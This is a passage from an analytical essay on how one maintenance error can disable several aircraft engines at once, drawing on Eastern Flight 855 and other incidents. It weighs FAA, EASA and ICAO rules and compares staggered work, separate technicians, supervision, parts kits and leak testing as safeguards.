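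The FAA said it left out the larger aircraft because of the cost. It strongly believed that every operator would benefit from an ETOPS maintenance programme, but thought the expense would be significant. It judged that the expense was not justified for the larger aircraft, which were already safe enough because their engines were reliable and they had more of them. It considered the cost justified for twins because of the probability of losing too much thrust.

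This reasoning works for independent failures. A four-engine aircraft is then far less likely than a twin to lose all its power, and the FAA could reasonably drop the requirement to report high shutdown rates. The reasoning is much less convincing for dual maintenance. Suppose a mechanic who makes a mistake on one engine has a 50% chance of repeating it on each of the others. A twin then loses both engines in half of such cases, and a four-engine aircraft loses all four in an eighth of them. If the chance of repetition is 95%, as it might be when every replacement part comes without its seals, the figures rise to 95% and 86%, so the extra engines give little protection.

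The FAA accepted a similar argument elsewhere in the same document. Dassault, which makes business jets, wanted aircraft with more than two engines excused from a flight test with all normal electrical power lost. The FAA refused, explaining that most such losses come from a common source that affects several generators or circuits, such as liquid leaking from a galley onto electrical equipment, and that aircraft with more engines are "not immune". A repeated maintenance error can also affect every engine, as happened when all four leaked on the Royal Air Force's BAe 146.

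The cost argument is also open to question, because the debate treated the maintenance programme as a single package. The programme included parts control, training, extra stock and pre-departure checks, and FedEx estimated that it would cost the company $17 million at the outset and $847,000 a year. The FAA disputed this, noting that most airlines already had much of what was needed. It put the cost of the whole final rule at $20.9 million for the industry over 16 years. The estimates it discussed did not include a separate figure for a limit on dual maintenance. Such a limit needs no new parts or equipment, but it does require extra maintenance visits, more for a four-engine aircraft than for a twin. It might still have been too expensive, but the FAA's reasoning does not show whether it was.

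### European and international rules

European law covers the three-engine case, but with a weaker requirement. Point 145.A.48 of Part-145, the European Union's regulation for maintenance organisations, requires them to have procedures that minimise the risk of repeating an error in identical tasks. This applies however many engines an airliner has and however far it flies from an airport. A European organisation servicing an L-1011 would therefore have to plan against the same mistake on all three engines. It could choose how to do so, and could still do the jobs in one visit if it controlled the risk in another way.

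The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has additional guidance for extended operations by twin-engine aircraft (ETOPS). This guidance, AMC 20-6, calls for procedures to keep an airline from applying identical maintenance to several similar elements of an ETOPS significant system. The FAA's approach is very similar, but its ban is in the regulation itself. AMC 20-6 is an "acceptable means of compliance", so an operator may propose a different method that meets the underlying law.

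The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency whose standards member states write into their own law, is less specific. Annex 6 to its founding convention requires each state to limit how far, in flying time, a twin-engine aircraft may be from an airport without special approval. States must consider the aircraft's maintenance programme before approving flights beyond that limit, which ICAO now calls extended diversion time operations. The annex does not prohibit identical work on both engines in one maintenance visit, so national regulators decide how strictly airlines must separate such jobs.

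## Spacing jobs apart and dividing them between people

Once an airline knows which jobs are too alike to do together, it has several ways to keep a mistake from being repeated on every engine. It can do the job on each engine at a different visit, give each engine to a different technician, have a second person watch a single technician, or control the parts that go to each engine. Separate visits protect against the widest range of mistakes. Controlling parts protects against far fewer, but they include the mistake on Flight 855.

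### Doing the job at different visits

Staggering means doing the same job on different engines at different maintenance visits. Suppose mechanics change the oil filter on engine 1 tonight and leave engine 2 until next week. If they fit the new filter badly, engine 1 leaks on the next flight, and the crew shut it down and land using engine 2, which nobody has worked on since it last ran well. The airline can then find out what went wrong before mechanics change the filter on engine 2.

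Spacing jobs apart works whether the mistake came from a tired mechanic, a faulty part, an unclear instruction or a poor leak test, because only one engine has the new mistake. With the other measures, the airline has to guess the cause in advance.

Staggering avoids having two engine shutdowns on the same flight, but it does not make mistakes rarer. Mechanics do as many jobs as before, and the aircraft makes more flights with a freshly serviced engine, so the airline might see slightly more single shutdowns. In the 20 months before Flight 855, Eastern's L-1011s had eight incidents of oil loss in which the crew shut down one engine. The NTSB found that in three of them, somebody had installed a chip detector without seals. This was the same mistake as on Flight 855, but the other two engines kept running.

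British Midland began staggering engine maintenance after one of its Boeing 737-400s lost almost all the oil from both engines on 23 February 1995. The aircraft had taken off from East Midlands Airport for Lanzarote and was near Daventry when it lost the oil. The crew landed at Luton 17 minutes after take-off. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found about 1.4 litres left in each engine's oil tank, out of a maximum of 17.

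The AAIB's *Report on the incident to a Boeing 737-400, G-OBMM near Daventry* (1996) traces the leak to work done the night before. Staff had examined the turbines of both engines with a borescope, an optical probe inserted through small ports. To bring every blade past the probe, they turned each engine's core through an opening in its gearbox. Nobody refitted the cover over this opening on either engine.

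Five months later, the airline limited borescope inspections on aircraft in service to one engine at a time, with at least one flight before inspecting the second. No ETOPS rule required this, because the airline had never flown ETOPS.

One flight would have exposed the missing covers, or the missing seals on Flight 855, because the oil ran out so fast, but it may not expose a slower fault. In April 2010, a technician at Exeter probably damaged the rubber seals on both engines' oil coolers while refitting them to a Dash 8, a twin-engine turboprop. According to the AAIB's *Bombardier DHC-8-102, SX-BIO* (2011), the aircraft then flew for 49 minutes to East Midlands to be repainted, and its crew noticed nothing unusual. On the return flight eight days later, the right engine lost oil pressure and the crew shut it down. They then saw that the left engine was leaking too, and diverted to Bristol.

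A summary of the case, *DH8A, en-route, near Bristol UK, 2010*, attributes the difference between the two flights to engine vibration or the first landing, either of which could have shifted the oil pipes slightly and made the cuts in the seals leak more. If the company had refitted one cooler before the first flight and the other after it, an uneventful flight would have wrongly suggested that the first job was sound. A supervisor at East Midlands did see oil spots under both engines on the ground, but the painting work kept him from opening the cowlings, the engines' outer covers. A colleague later told him the oil was probably left over from an earlier leak.

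Staggering depends on a gap long enough for likely faults to appear and on somebody examining the first engine before work starts on the second. The US rule does not set a minimum number of flights between the two visits. Staggering also does not remove a lasting cause. If the manual is wrong, mechanics will repeat the mistake on engine 2 unless a problem on engine 1 has already revealed it, and a fault that stays hidden for months can end up on both engines.

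The main drawback of spacing jobs apart is that mechanics have to open up the aircraft twice and planners have to track a separate schedule for each engine. This may not be much of a burden for a frequent job. If an L-1011 flew about seven hours a day, Eastern's 22-hour limit would have come up every third night, and the airline could have changed one detector each night instead of three at once. It would have used the same number of detectors, but the aircraft would have needed to spend every night at a station equipped for the check.

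After the Royal Air Force's BAe 146 lost oil from all four engines, Dunsford wrote in a reader's letter to Flight International, *Disaster avoided, but could changes in*, that engineers commonly checked every chip detector on an aircraft at the same time. He thought it could not be too difficult to check them at different times. That is fair for a short job on an aircraft that flies every day, but spacing jobs apart is much harder during an overhaul, when the aircraft may not fly for weeks. British Midland made an exception for overhauls, allowing its staff to inspect both engines if they also carried out a duplicate inspection of every cover and plug they had removed.

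### Giving each engine to a different technician

An airline that cannot avoid dual maintenance must either assign a different technician to each affected system or have one technician do the work under the direct supervision of a second qualified individual (section 121.374(c)(2), in eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*).

Using different technicians guards against failures caused by one person's slip, bad habit or lack of training. The BAe 146 incident is the clearest example. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the person who fitted chip detectors without seals to all four engines had no training in engine maintenance and did not consult the manual. Nobody supervised the work. A trained technician on even one of the engines might well have noticed that the seals were missing.

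It would not have been certain, however. As on Flight 855, the usual source had no replacement detectors, so the parts came from elsewhere. The two licensed, experienced mechanics at Eastern did not check for seals either.

Two technicians at the same airline also tend to share habits. After the Daventry incident, British Midland asked its line engineers, who look after aircraft between flights, whether they did the engine run that the manual required after a borescope inspection. Only about half of those authorised to do the inspection routinely did. The airline's stores had also issued fewer new O-rings than the inspections required, which showed that engineers were reusing old ones against the manual's instructions. If two of these engineers had taken one engine each, they might easily have skipped the same steps.

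Boeing and the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) trusted the use of separate staff more than these cases justify. In July 1995, Boeing advised airlines to use either different staff or separate visits for work on similar systems, without preferring one to the other. A CAA leaflet quoted in the AAIB's Dash 8 report put staggering first, but said that where it was impractical, separate teams and suitable tests "should ensure a similar level of system integrity". That is too optimistic if both teams draw parts from the same shelf or have learned to skip the same test.

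Using different technicians helps most if each does the whole job on one engine, from opening it to closing it. At Daventry, the work was divided in a way that gave less protection. A line engineer removed the cover from engine 1, then handed the inspection over to the night controller of base maintenance, the department that does longer work in the hangar. The controller brought in an unlicensed fitter, who removed the cover from engine 2 and later closed both engines, forgetting to refit either cover.

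A similar division of work caused trouble on another Dash 8 in Abu Dhabi in September 2012. *The Missing Igniters*, the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's summary of the official investigation, describes how an engineer removed one igniter from each engine for a turbine wash. He told two mechanics to wash the engines, but did not say which kind of wash he wanted or that he had already opened them. They washed the compressors, which did not involve the igniters, and reported that the washes were complete. The engineer assumed they meant the turbine washes and signed off the work without looking.

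The aircraft left with 46 passengers for an oil and gas island, and hot gas escaped through the open hole in each engine. A passenger noticed paint blistering on one engine's cowling, and the crew landed 10 minutes after take-off. Three people had worked on the engines, but they had split the job by stage, so one misunderstanding between stages affected both engines. If one person had opened, washed and closed the left engine and another had done the same on the right, each would only have had to remember what he had removed himself.

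Dividing the jobs between people requires a second qualified person, who may not be available. At East Midlands, only one line engineer was authorised to do borescope inspections. On the night before the Daventry incident, his shift had four people instead of six to look after eight aircraft.

Dividing a rare job also gives each technician less practice. British Midland required staff to do two of these inspections a year to keep their authorisation, and the night controller had done only one in the preceding year. He took on the job partly because he feared losing his authorisation. Spreading a rare job among more people may make a repeated mistake less likely but a single mistake more likely.

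### Having a second person watch

Under option (ii), one technician does the job on both engines while a second qualified person supervises directly. The supervisor can catch a slip as it happens if they are watching at the right moment. For a chip detector's O-rings, that moment is before the detector goes into the engine.

An inspection after the work is finished can miss damage that someone watching the work might have seen. At Exeter, a licensed engineer inspected the Dash 8's refitted oil coolers and countersigned the work, but the pipes hid the damaged seals. European rules at the time also let a technician working alone on several similar systems re-inspect his own work after finishing them all, but the AAIB pointed out that this would not have revealed the damage.

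Supervision adds a shared element, because the same supervisor oversees both engines. It can also make each person less careful. At Daventry, the fitter trusted the controller to correct any mistakes he made. The controller thought the fitter was competent and kept leaving the hangar to deal with a propeller and other problems. He inspected both engines after the fitter had finished and missed both covers, each hanging on a wire lanyard against a gearbox painted the same grey. The engine's manufacturer had introduced the lanyard to keep the cover in view after five earlier cases of forgotten covers, but four more cases followed on engines that had it.

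The controller was nominally supervising but was absent for much of the work. Section 121.374 does not define "direct supervision", but the requirement is useful only if it means that the supervisor stays with the technician and watches each critical step. Even then, it would have protected Flight 855 only if the supervisor had known that the mechanic had to fit the seals himself, and Eastern's general foreman did not know this.

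Option (ii) saves little labour compared with option (i), since both take two people. A supervisor who is watching closely cannot do other work, and the technician has to work on the engines one after the other. Option (ii) makes most sense when only one of the two people has recent experience of the job.

The FAA's 2008 advisory circular confuses the two options. It lists three things that an airline must ensure "at a minimum":

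- separate ETOPS-qualified people perform the tasks;
- the same technician does the work on each element under the direct supervision of a second ETOPS-qualified person;
- the airline verifies the work before the aircraft enters the ETOPS area of operation.

The circular's list joins these items with "and", but the regulation has "or" between the first two. Taken literally, the list is impossible to follow, because the same technician cannot do both jobs while separate people do them. Only the regulation is binding, so an airline may choose either option.

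The mismatch is probably a drafting slip. The circular later allows one technician, as an exception, to do both jobs and the ground test if someone from the airline's central maintenance control supervises and a flight test follows. This exception would be pointless if the FAA always required separate people. The exception also adds a safeguard missing from section 121.374, which does not expressly stop the technician who did the work from doing the ground test.

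### Controlling parts and kits

On Flight 855, two mechanics made the same mistake because both used stockroom parts that had no seals. An airline can guard against this by supplying a separate kit for each engine. For the chip detector, the kit would hold one detector and two new O-rings. A mechanic who forgot the rings, or believed a colleague had already fitted them, would find them still in the packet and see the mistake. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends strict controls on how staff prepare and store such kits.

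The parts control that ETOPS rules require is narrower. Under paragraph (g) of section 121.374, an airline's programme must ensure that parts are properly identified, so that the aircraft keeps its approved configuration. The FAA's circular applies this to parts that an airline has borrowed, pooled with others, repaired or overhauled. An airline could follow these provisions and still issue a chip detector without seals. Nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that Eastern's detectors were the wrong type. To prevent a repeat of Flight 855, the airline would also have to check that each kit was complete.

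Counting parts can reveal mistakes as well as prevent them. British Midland compared the number of O-rings issued with the number of engines inspected and discovered that its engineers were reusing rings. Each gearbox cover needed two new ones. If the stores had issued four rings for the inspection before the Daventry incident, all four would have been left over in the morning, and somebody might have asked why.

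The same applies to parts and equipment that mechanics remove or add temporarily. In Abu Dhabi, the engineer left the igniters loose inside the engine compartments. If he had put them in protective bags and kept them with the paperwork, he would have had both in front of him when he signed.

The Flight Safety Foundation describes a case, taken from Boeing, in which the crew of a 747-100 abandoned their take-off from San Francisco because the engines would not give enough power. During a maintenance check, somebody had fitted stops to limit the throttles' travel, and nobody had removed them. Counting the stops back in would have prevented this, but assigning a different technician to each engine would not have, because the stops were on the throttles in the cockpit. The wrong dose of a fuel additive could similarly reach every engine, however the airline divided the engine work.

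Parts control does not prevent poor technique. The technician at Exeter used four new O-rings with the correct part number, but the oil pipes did not line up with the coolers, and he probably cut the O-rings by forcing the pipes in. The staff who refitted the coolers after the incident found the job easier once they had loosened a clamp and disconnected a hose, steps that the manual did not mention. A second technician using the same manual might have damaged the O-rings on the other engine in the same way.

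Kits can also introduce a new shared cause of failure. If one person assembles the kits for both engines, he may leave the seals out of both. The foreman's cabinet at Eastern was already a kind of kit system, but no one was clearly responsible for it. Mechanics still need to check each kit's contents. Apart from that, kits mostly add work in the stores, which usually costs less than another maintenance visit.

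### What the engines shared in each case

Boeing's other examples involve oil systems. They include the 747 that landed in Rome with two engines shut down, and a 747-100 whose crew shut down engine 2 during descent and engine 3 eight minutes before landing. In both engines on the 747-100, somebody had incorrectly installed the ring that holds an oil filter in place.

In a more recent case, in 2013, a British Airways Airbus A319 lost the doors covering the fans of both engines as it took off from Heathrow, because somebody had left them unlatched during maintenance. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers reported that this punctured a fuel pipe on the right engine, which caught fire as the crew returned to land. Nobody was hurt. Aerossurance links the mistake to an understaffed night shift working too much overtime. Two technicians from that shift might both have been tired, even if each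 had worked on only one engine.

The table applies the measures to each case. Some judgements are uncertain, especially for the 747s, because Boeing's short accounts omit who did the work.

| Case | What the engines shared | What would probably have broken the link | What might have left it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern L-1011, Flight 855, 1983 | Parts without seals, a belief that somebody else fitted them, and one leak test that was too short | Staggering, or a complete kit for each engine | Different technicians, which Eastern used |
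| British Midland 737-400, Daventry, 1995 | The fitter who closed both engines, the controller who checked them, and the omitted engine run | Staggering, or one technician for the whole job on each engine | Supervision by somebody who keeps leaving |
| Royal Air Force BAe 146, 1997 | One untrained person and parts without seals | Staggering, complete kits, or a trained supervisor | A second untrained person |
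| Boeing 747-200, Rome | The same mistake in fitting two oil filters | Staggering | Different technicians, if the instructions were at fault |
| Boeing 747-100, shutdowns during descent | The same mistake in fitting two retaining rings | Staggering | Different technicians, if the instructions were at fault |
| Boeing 747-100, San Francisco | Stops left on the throttles | Counting equipment back in | A different technician for each engine |
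| Dash 8, Exeter to Bristol, 2010 | One technician, a manual that omitted useful steps, and no specific leak check of the coolers | Staggering, with a close look at the first engine before work on the second | Correct parts, which the technician used |
| Dash 8, Abu Dhabi, 2012 | One engineer who opened both engines, and a vague spoken instruction | Staggering, one person for the whole job on each engine, or bags for removed parts | Different people for different stages |
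| British Airways A319, Heathrow, 2013 | Unlatched doors after maintenance by an overworked shift | Staggering | Different technicians from the same tired shift |

Staggering appears in every row but one, but the table overstates its advantage over the other measures because it includes only cases in which a mistake affected several engines. If a second technician fits the seals that the first forgot, or a mechanic notices a leftover O-ring and goes back to the engine, at most one engine has a problem, and the case does not appear here. By the time of the AAIB's Daventry report, airlines had recorded nine cases of forgotten gearbox covers on that type of engine, seven of which involved only one engine. The AAIB did not report how many of the seven followed work on both engines, so the figures cannot show how often separating the work had helped.

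Four of the mistakes involved parts that staff had opened or removed to reach another: gearbox covers, oil coolers, igniters and fan doors. A planner who looks only at the name of a job can easily miss these steps. The company at Exeter had a list of critical tasks that the same person should not do on both engines without at least a re-inspection. The list included oil filters, chip detectors and oil filler caps, but not oil coolers.

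The job at Exeter was also a landing gear repair, so nobody thought of it as engine work. An engineer had the coolers removed because he believed they were in the way, but the repair turned out not to require it. To separate such work, an airline has to list everything mechanics will disturb on each engine, including parts they will only move aside. After Daventry, the AAIB recommended that mechanics sign separately for refitting each disturbed item if a mistake in refitting it could endanger the aircraft.

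## Testing the work before flight and reading the failures that follow

An airline that separates jobs, divides them between people and issues complete kits will still let some mistakes through. It can try to catch them by testing the finished work before flight and by treating trouble in one engine as possible evidence about how it maintains all of them. Eastern had a leak test and a record of 12 earlier incidents, but still did not prevent the loss of oil on Flight 855.

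### The test after dual maintenance

If an airline cannot avoid dual maintenance, section 121.374(c)(2)(iii) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a qualified individual to test afterwards that the completed work functions. This verification test is required whether two technicians did the jobs or one did both under supervision. It must always include a ground test, but a flight test is required only if the airline's verification programme calls for one.

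Paragraph (d) of the same section requires each airline to have such a programme for its ETOPS significant systems. The programme must make clear who starts a check and what that person must do. The regulation sets no durations or pass marks, so these have to come from maintenance manuals. According to the FAA's 2008 circular, the checks in those manuals often include running the engine on the ground and then looking for leaks.

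The FAA considers a ground check sufficient in most cases, but some conditions are hard to reproduce on the ground. The FAA's example is a new part in the auxiliary power unit that could affect whether the unit starts at cruising altitude after two hours in the cold. An airline may do such in-flight checks with passengers aboard, as long as it finishes them before the ETOPS entry point, where a twin-engine airplane first goes more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport.

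On a flight from an island, the aircraft may reach the entry point after about an hour, before the unit has had time to get cold. In that case, the circular lets the crew take off with the unit running, shut it down two hours before the descent and restart it before the descent begins. The aircraft passes the entry point before the crew have completed the check, which is hard to reconcile with the regulation, although the unit is working at the time.

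In-flight checks are much better suited to a fault in one system than to a mistake repeated on both engines. If a mistake could stop every engine, the airline has to find it on the ground. Staying within 60 minutes of an airport protects a crew who lose one engine during the check, because they can get there on the other, but it does little for a crew who lose both. On Flight 855, the crew shut down one engine 19 minutes after departure and the other two had failed by 37 minutes, well within the time an in-flight check might take.

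The regulation also requires a service check immediately before each ETOPS flight, which the FAA has usually taken to mean within two to four hours of departure. This check covers oil levels and consumption. It probably would not have revealed the missing seals on Flight 855, because the engines had barely turned since the mechanics changed the detectors.

### Why the leak check found nothing

Eastern added its leak check to the work card in December 1981. The card required mechanics to motor the engine and look for leaks at the detector, but didn't specify for how long. The two mechanics thought 10 seconds was enough. Their general foreman expected them to continue until the oil pressure peaked, but he had no minimum time in mind. None of the three knew how far the oil had to travel to reach the detector. The NTSB called the 10 seconds a guess and concluded that Eastern had not thoroughly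 planned the check before putting it on the card.

After the accident, Eastern found in tests that a leak showed after about 20 seconds of motoring. It then required motoring to last between 30 seconds and two minutes. The NTSB believed that a better-defined check would have exposed the missing seals if the mechanics had followed it.

The short check failed on all three engines because it stopped before the oil arrived. Such a check misses the leak every time, so repeating it on three engines gives no more protection than doing it on one. If a proper leak check missed an unsealed detector one time in 20, and the misses were independent, it would miss three unsealed detectors only one time in 8,000.

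The check also gave the mechanics false reassurance. Detectors with and without seals look the same after 10 seconds of motoring, so seeing no oil didn't show that the seals were there. Mechanics who motored engines this briefly would have got a clean result almost every night, and each result would have seemed to confirm that both the work and the test were sound.

Eastern had earlier evidence that the check was not working. After the check became part of the card, aircraft twice took off with seals missing from an engine, following work in New York in January 1982 and in Miami in March 1983. Either the mechanics had skipped the check or it had failed to show the leak. Either way, the check needed a closer look, but Eastern blamed the mechanics and left the card unchanged.

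### What a valid test needs

A useful test must first reveal a known fault. For example, an airline could fit a chip detector without seals to an engine on the ground, motor the engine and time how long the oil takes to appear. Mechanics would then know how long to motor an engine before the absence of a leak rules out missing seals.

They would also need to know that 30 seconds of motoring might not reveal a missing detector, because an engine without one only seeps oil. Three of Eastern's 12 incidents involved this mistake. Somebody has to check directly that the detector is in place.

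The test also needs a stated duration with some margin. Eastern's 30 seconds left about 10 seconds in case the oil moved more slowly or the mechanic was slow to see it. The foreman's method of waiting for the pressure to peak might also have worked, if someone had first confirmed that the oil reaches the detector by then.

Finally, someone who did not do the work should take part in the test, as the Flight Safety Foundation recommends for ground checks after engine maintenance. A person who has just closed an engine tends to believe he closed it properly, and a colleague has less reason to believe that. The US regulation requires only that the tester be qualified.

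On Flight 855, a different tester alone would probably not have helped, because even the foreman could not say how long to motor an engine. A second person makes a good test more reliable but cannot fix one that is too short.

Tests can catch these errors only if someone does them. The Royal Air Force required ground checks of the engines on its BAe 146, but nobody did them before the aircraft took off with seals missing from all four engines. The FAA's circular tells airlines to name the person responsible for completing each verification and to have a way of making sure it happens. If a type of engine cannot be tested adequately on the ground, the Flight Safety Foundation recommends a test flight before the aircraft returns to service.

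### Twelve incidents in 20 months

Between September 1981 and March 1983, Eastern had 12 incidents in which an RB211 lost oil because of its chip detector or the seals. In eight of them the crew shut down one engine, and seven ended in an unscheduled landing. The table groups the NTSB's list by cause.

| Cause | Incidents | Engine shut down | Where mechanics did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring seals missing | 4 | 3 | Miami (2), Atlanta, New York |
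| Detector missing | 3 | 1 | Miami (2), Atlanta |
| Detector badly installed | 2 | 2 | New York, Boston |
| Seals leaking, deteriorated or damaged | 3 | 2 | Miami (3) |

Eastern and the FAA reacted to the first incidents. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Eastern told the airline's director of line maintenance that the FAA would impose a new procedure unless Eastern corrected the problem. Eastern revised the card in December 1981 and issued the special training procedure that the two mechanics on Flight 855 never read. In January 1982, FAA inspectors discussed the changes with Eastern's managers, from vice president to foremen.

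Eight more incidents followed. Each time, the director reread the card and was satisfied with it, and supervisors at the station investigated who had made the mistake. The mechanic received a letter of reprimand, retraining or a suspension without pay. The FAA reviewed each investigation and made sure Eastern had disciplined and retrained the people involved. Its inspector considered each incident isolated and did not regard them together as a major safety problem.

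Eastern's engineers had asked other airlines that flew the RB211 and learned that they changed detectors in essentially the same way, without as many shutdowns. Eastern concluded that the procedure was valid and that its own mechanics were making mistakes.

This reasoning left out the possibility that Eastern's mechanics were not following the procedure. They were signing for new seals they had not fitted, so Eastern could learn very little about their work by comparing itself with other airlines. If mechanics at only one airline keep making a mistake, the cause is most likely something at that airline, such as its training, parts supply or supervision.

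On 2 December 1982, an engine lost oil because its seals had deteriorated. The card had required new seals at every check for a year, and Eastern did the check at least every 40 flight-hours. Seals that new should not have deteriorated unless they were already old when they came from stores. More likely, somebody had signed for new seals and left the old ones in place. Eastern's director of line maintenance later suggested that mechanics had sometimes cleaned and reused detectors without changing the seals.

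### Why other airlines had fewer shutdowns

The NTSB compared Eastern with three other US airlines that flew the RB211 on L-1011s. Two had never had a shutdown related to the detectors. The third had three in 1982, when detectors fell out, and another in early 1983 from a leaking seal. Eastern had four in 1982, only one more than the third airline, although the FAA's inspector testified that no other airline had had similar problems. The NTSB did not give the size of the third airline's fleet, so the rates may have differed more than the counts.

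The NTSB did not establish why the records differed, but it found several differences in the work. The most important was probably Eastern's rule of fitting new seals at every check, since seven of its 12 incidents involved seals. Two of the other airlines had drilled holes in their detectors and fitted safety pins. One used only a newer "tri-wing" detector, and the other two were changing to it.

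Testing explains the difference less well. One airline ran each engine after changing the detector, but two neither ran nor motored theirs. At least one of the airlines with no detector-related shutdowns must therefore have avoided them without testing its engines. Testing matters most when the maintenance before it is unreliable, as it was at Eastern.

### How single failures reveal a shared fault

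A shared fault may disable only one engine the first time it causes trouble. Suppose an airline's mechanics never check detectors for seals, and one detector in 1,000 reaches them without any. If they change three detectors a night on an aircraft, about one night in 330 will leave it with an unsealed engine. If the unsealed detectors turn up independently, all three engines will be unsealed only one night in a billion. The airline will see a long series of single-engine failures that the aircraft survives.

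Those seemingly separate mistakes come from a habit that is present on every engine every night. It doesn't do more harm only because the stockroom supplies sealed detectors. When the stockroom supplies three unsealed detectors at once, as it did on 5 May 1983, the mechanics fit all three. Each earlier incident with missing seals had already shown that a mechanic could miss an unsealed detector, and the two after December 1981 had shown that adding a leak check to the card did not reliably prevent this. Those weaknesses mattered more than which mechanic did the work.

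An airline can distinguish a shared fault from individual carelessness by the pattern of failures. If a few careless mechanics are responsible, the failures should cluster around their work and largely stop after they are retrained. Eastern's incidents followed work in four cities. In November 1981, two aircraft lost oil through missing seals within three days, one after work in Atlanta and the other after work in Miami. On 14 January 1982, there were two incidents, after work in New York and Atlanta. The incidents continued after Eastern had disciplined and retrained staff.

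The pattern was easier to see afterwards than at the time. Eastern had no incident with missing seals for nearly 14 months after January 1982, so the new card may have seemed to work. Most of the incidents in that period involved missing detectors or defective seals and could have looked like different problems, though all the incidents were failures to complete the same short job correctly.

False alarms also obscured the pattern. After fan shafts broke on three RB211s in 1981, two of them at Eastern, crews had orders to shut down an engine at the first sign of vibration, and many of the warnings were false. Eastern's monthly figures add up to 207 RB211 shutdowns from September 1981 to April 1983. Detector problems caused only eight of these, which made them easy to miss in the total.

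Eastern's reporting added to the difficulty. Its main computer programme for reliability recorded shutdowns, delays and cancellations, so it left out missing detectors that had caused none of these. Managers discussed such cases on a daily conference call instead. The Miami maintenance manager knew of some incidents but learned only after the accident that there had been 12. The airline's Flight Safety Department, which was supposed to look for trends, did not receive all the reports. In 1983 Eastern also cut the post of the analyst who entered the data.

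These obstacles do not excuse the director of line maintenance or the FAA's inspector, who both knew of every incident. The NTSB concluded that Eastern should have recognized a systemic problem from the running total of incidents, and that the FAA should have seen that the failures were not just the fault of individuals.

### What changed after the accident

Eastern issued a new work card on 17 May 1983. From then on, every detector came with its O-ring seals in a separate attached package. Mechanics now had to fit the seals themselves, so they could no longer assume that someone else had done it, the belief that had led to the accident. Along with the new time limits for motoring, Eastern got permission to use safety pins and began replacing old detectors with the tri-wing type as they wore out. It also began sending all its daily maintenance reports to the Flight Safety Department, but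 didn't add staff to analyse them.

The new instructions were slow to reach the people who needed them. On 16 May, the day before the card came out, the general foreman of the night shift testified that he knew of no new procedures for installing detectors or motoring engines, which surprised his manager.

FAA inspectors began watching how Eastern issued and carried out its work cards, at varying hours so that they saw every shift. They searched the stock of detectors at each station that did the check and removed any packaged in the old way. In June, the FAA began a 60-day programme of extra scrutiny for all airlines in its Southern Region. An intensive audit of Eastern in July produced 11 findings on maintenance, which the airline had corrected by 26 August.

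When the NTSB adopted its report in March 1984, Eastern had gone ten months without shutting down an RB211 because of a badly installed detector. At the earlier rate, it would have had about four such shutdowns. The NTSB took this as proof that the problem had been solvable. The record is good evidence that the measures worked as a group, but Eastern changed too many things at once to show which mattered most. The other three airlines also reported no such shutdowns since May 1983, so publicity about the accident may have made mechanics everywhere more careful.

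In its letter of 29 March 1984, the NTSB made two recommendations to the FAA about maintenance oversight:

- A-84-8 asked the FAA to analyse the maintenance data that airlines report, rank the failure trends by their importance for safety and give the results to its inspectors.
- A-84-9 asked it to require principal maintenance inspectors to document and report periodically on whether the corrections that the FAA had ordered were working.

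The FAA inspected Eastern about 500 times between October 1982 and May 1983 but did not use the data to look for trends, so the NTSB described the FAA's oversight as "reactive rather than prospective." The inspector did not request figures from the FAA's database of service difficulties, or ask before the accident whether other airlines had the same trouble.

But better trend data might not have changed his mind. He already knew of all 12 incidents, and the database would have added little because nobody had entered Eastern's cases in it. A search found only three detector-related incidents across all airlines. A-84-9 dealt more directly with what went wrong. An inspector required to report on the results of the December 1981 card would have had to explain why aircraft were still losing oil, which would have given him a good reason to watch a mechanic change a detector.

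### Monitoring today

Airlines that fly twins under ETOPS must now report every unplanned engine shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours, along with other events such as diversions caused by a fault and failures of ETOPS significant systems. They must investigate the cause of each event and take corrective action that the FAA accepts. The circular also applies this to flights on which an ETOPS aircraft stays close to airports. Because the list includes failures that did not lead to a shutdown, it should capture the kind of cases that Eastern's reliability programme left out.

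An airline must also calculate its engine shutdown rate over the past 12 months. If the rate exceeds a limit, the airline has to review its operations for "common cause effects and systemic errors" and report to the FAA within 30 days. The limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. It is 0.03 for flights up to 180 minutes away, or up to 207 minutes in the North Pacific, and 0.02 for flights that go farther from an airport.

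In a large fleet, the shutdown rate can stay within the limit despite a shared fault. A hundred twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 800,000 engine-hours, so a limit of 0.03 per 1,000 engine-hours allows 24 shutdowns a year without a review. Eight of those could come from one bad habit in the workshop. In a small fleet, the limit is almost too sensitive. Two such aircraft accumulate 16,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of about 0.06, above all three limits.

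In its circular, the FAA recognises the problem with small fleets and says that a particular event may call for corrective action even when the rate is within the limit. If the FAA traces an unacceptable rate to a systemic fault in an airline's maintenance, it may reduce how far from an airport the airline can fly.

The reports on individual events are therefore the more important protection, but their usefulness depends on how people read them. Eastern reported its incidents and investigated them one by one. An airline could do the same today, blaming a different mechanic each time, and satisfy an FAA office that shared its view. The regulation expressly requires a search for common causes only when the shutdown rate is too high.

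Oil monitoring can give an earlier warning. The airline must continuously record oil consumption and compare the amount added before each ETOPS flight with the running average to spot a sudden increase. The circular suggests also noting the oil quantity after shorter flights. If mechanics top up an engine only occasionally and keep poor records, they cannot tell whether it has used the oil slowly over many hours or has just begun to leak.

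Monitoring oil consumption would help with a slow leak, such as the seepage from an engine with no detector. A rise in consumption on both engines soon after the same job would be an especially useful sign of a repeated mistake. But monitoring would not have protected Flight 855, because it relies on oil lost during earlier flights, and all three engines ran out of oil on the first flight after the work.

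The Code of Federal Regulations imposes these monitoring requirements only on twins used for ETOPS. But the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 1999 that several US carriers were using ETOPS maintenance practices on aircraft whose routes did not require them.

### Why the crew suspected the gauges

At 9:23, the crew of Flight 855 told air traffic control that all three engines showed no oil pressure and no oil, but that they believed the indications were faulty because the chance of a real loss on all three was "almost nil". They asked Eastern's technical centre in Miami whether one electrical fault could affect all the instruments. The centre replied that the oil quantity gauges shared a power supply. The flight engineer checked the circuit breaker and found nothing wrong. Engine 3 then stopped.

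The crew were weighing three separate oil leaks against one instrument fault as explanations. Of the two, they were right to think the instrument fault more likely, but they did not consider that one servicing error might have caused all three leaks.

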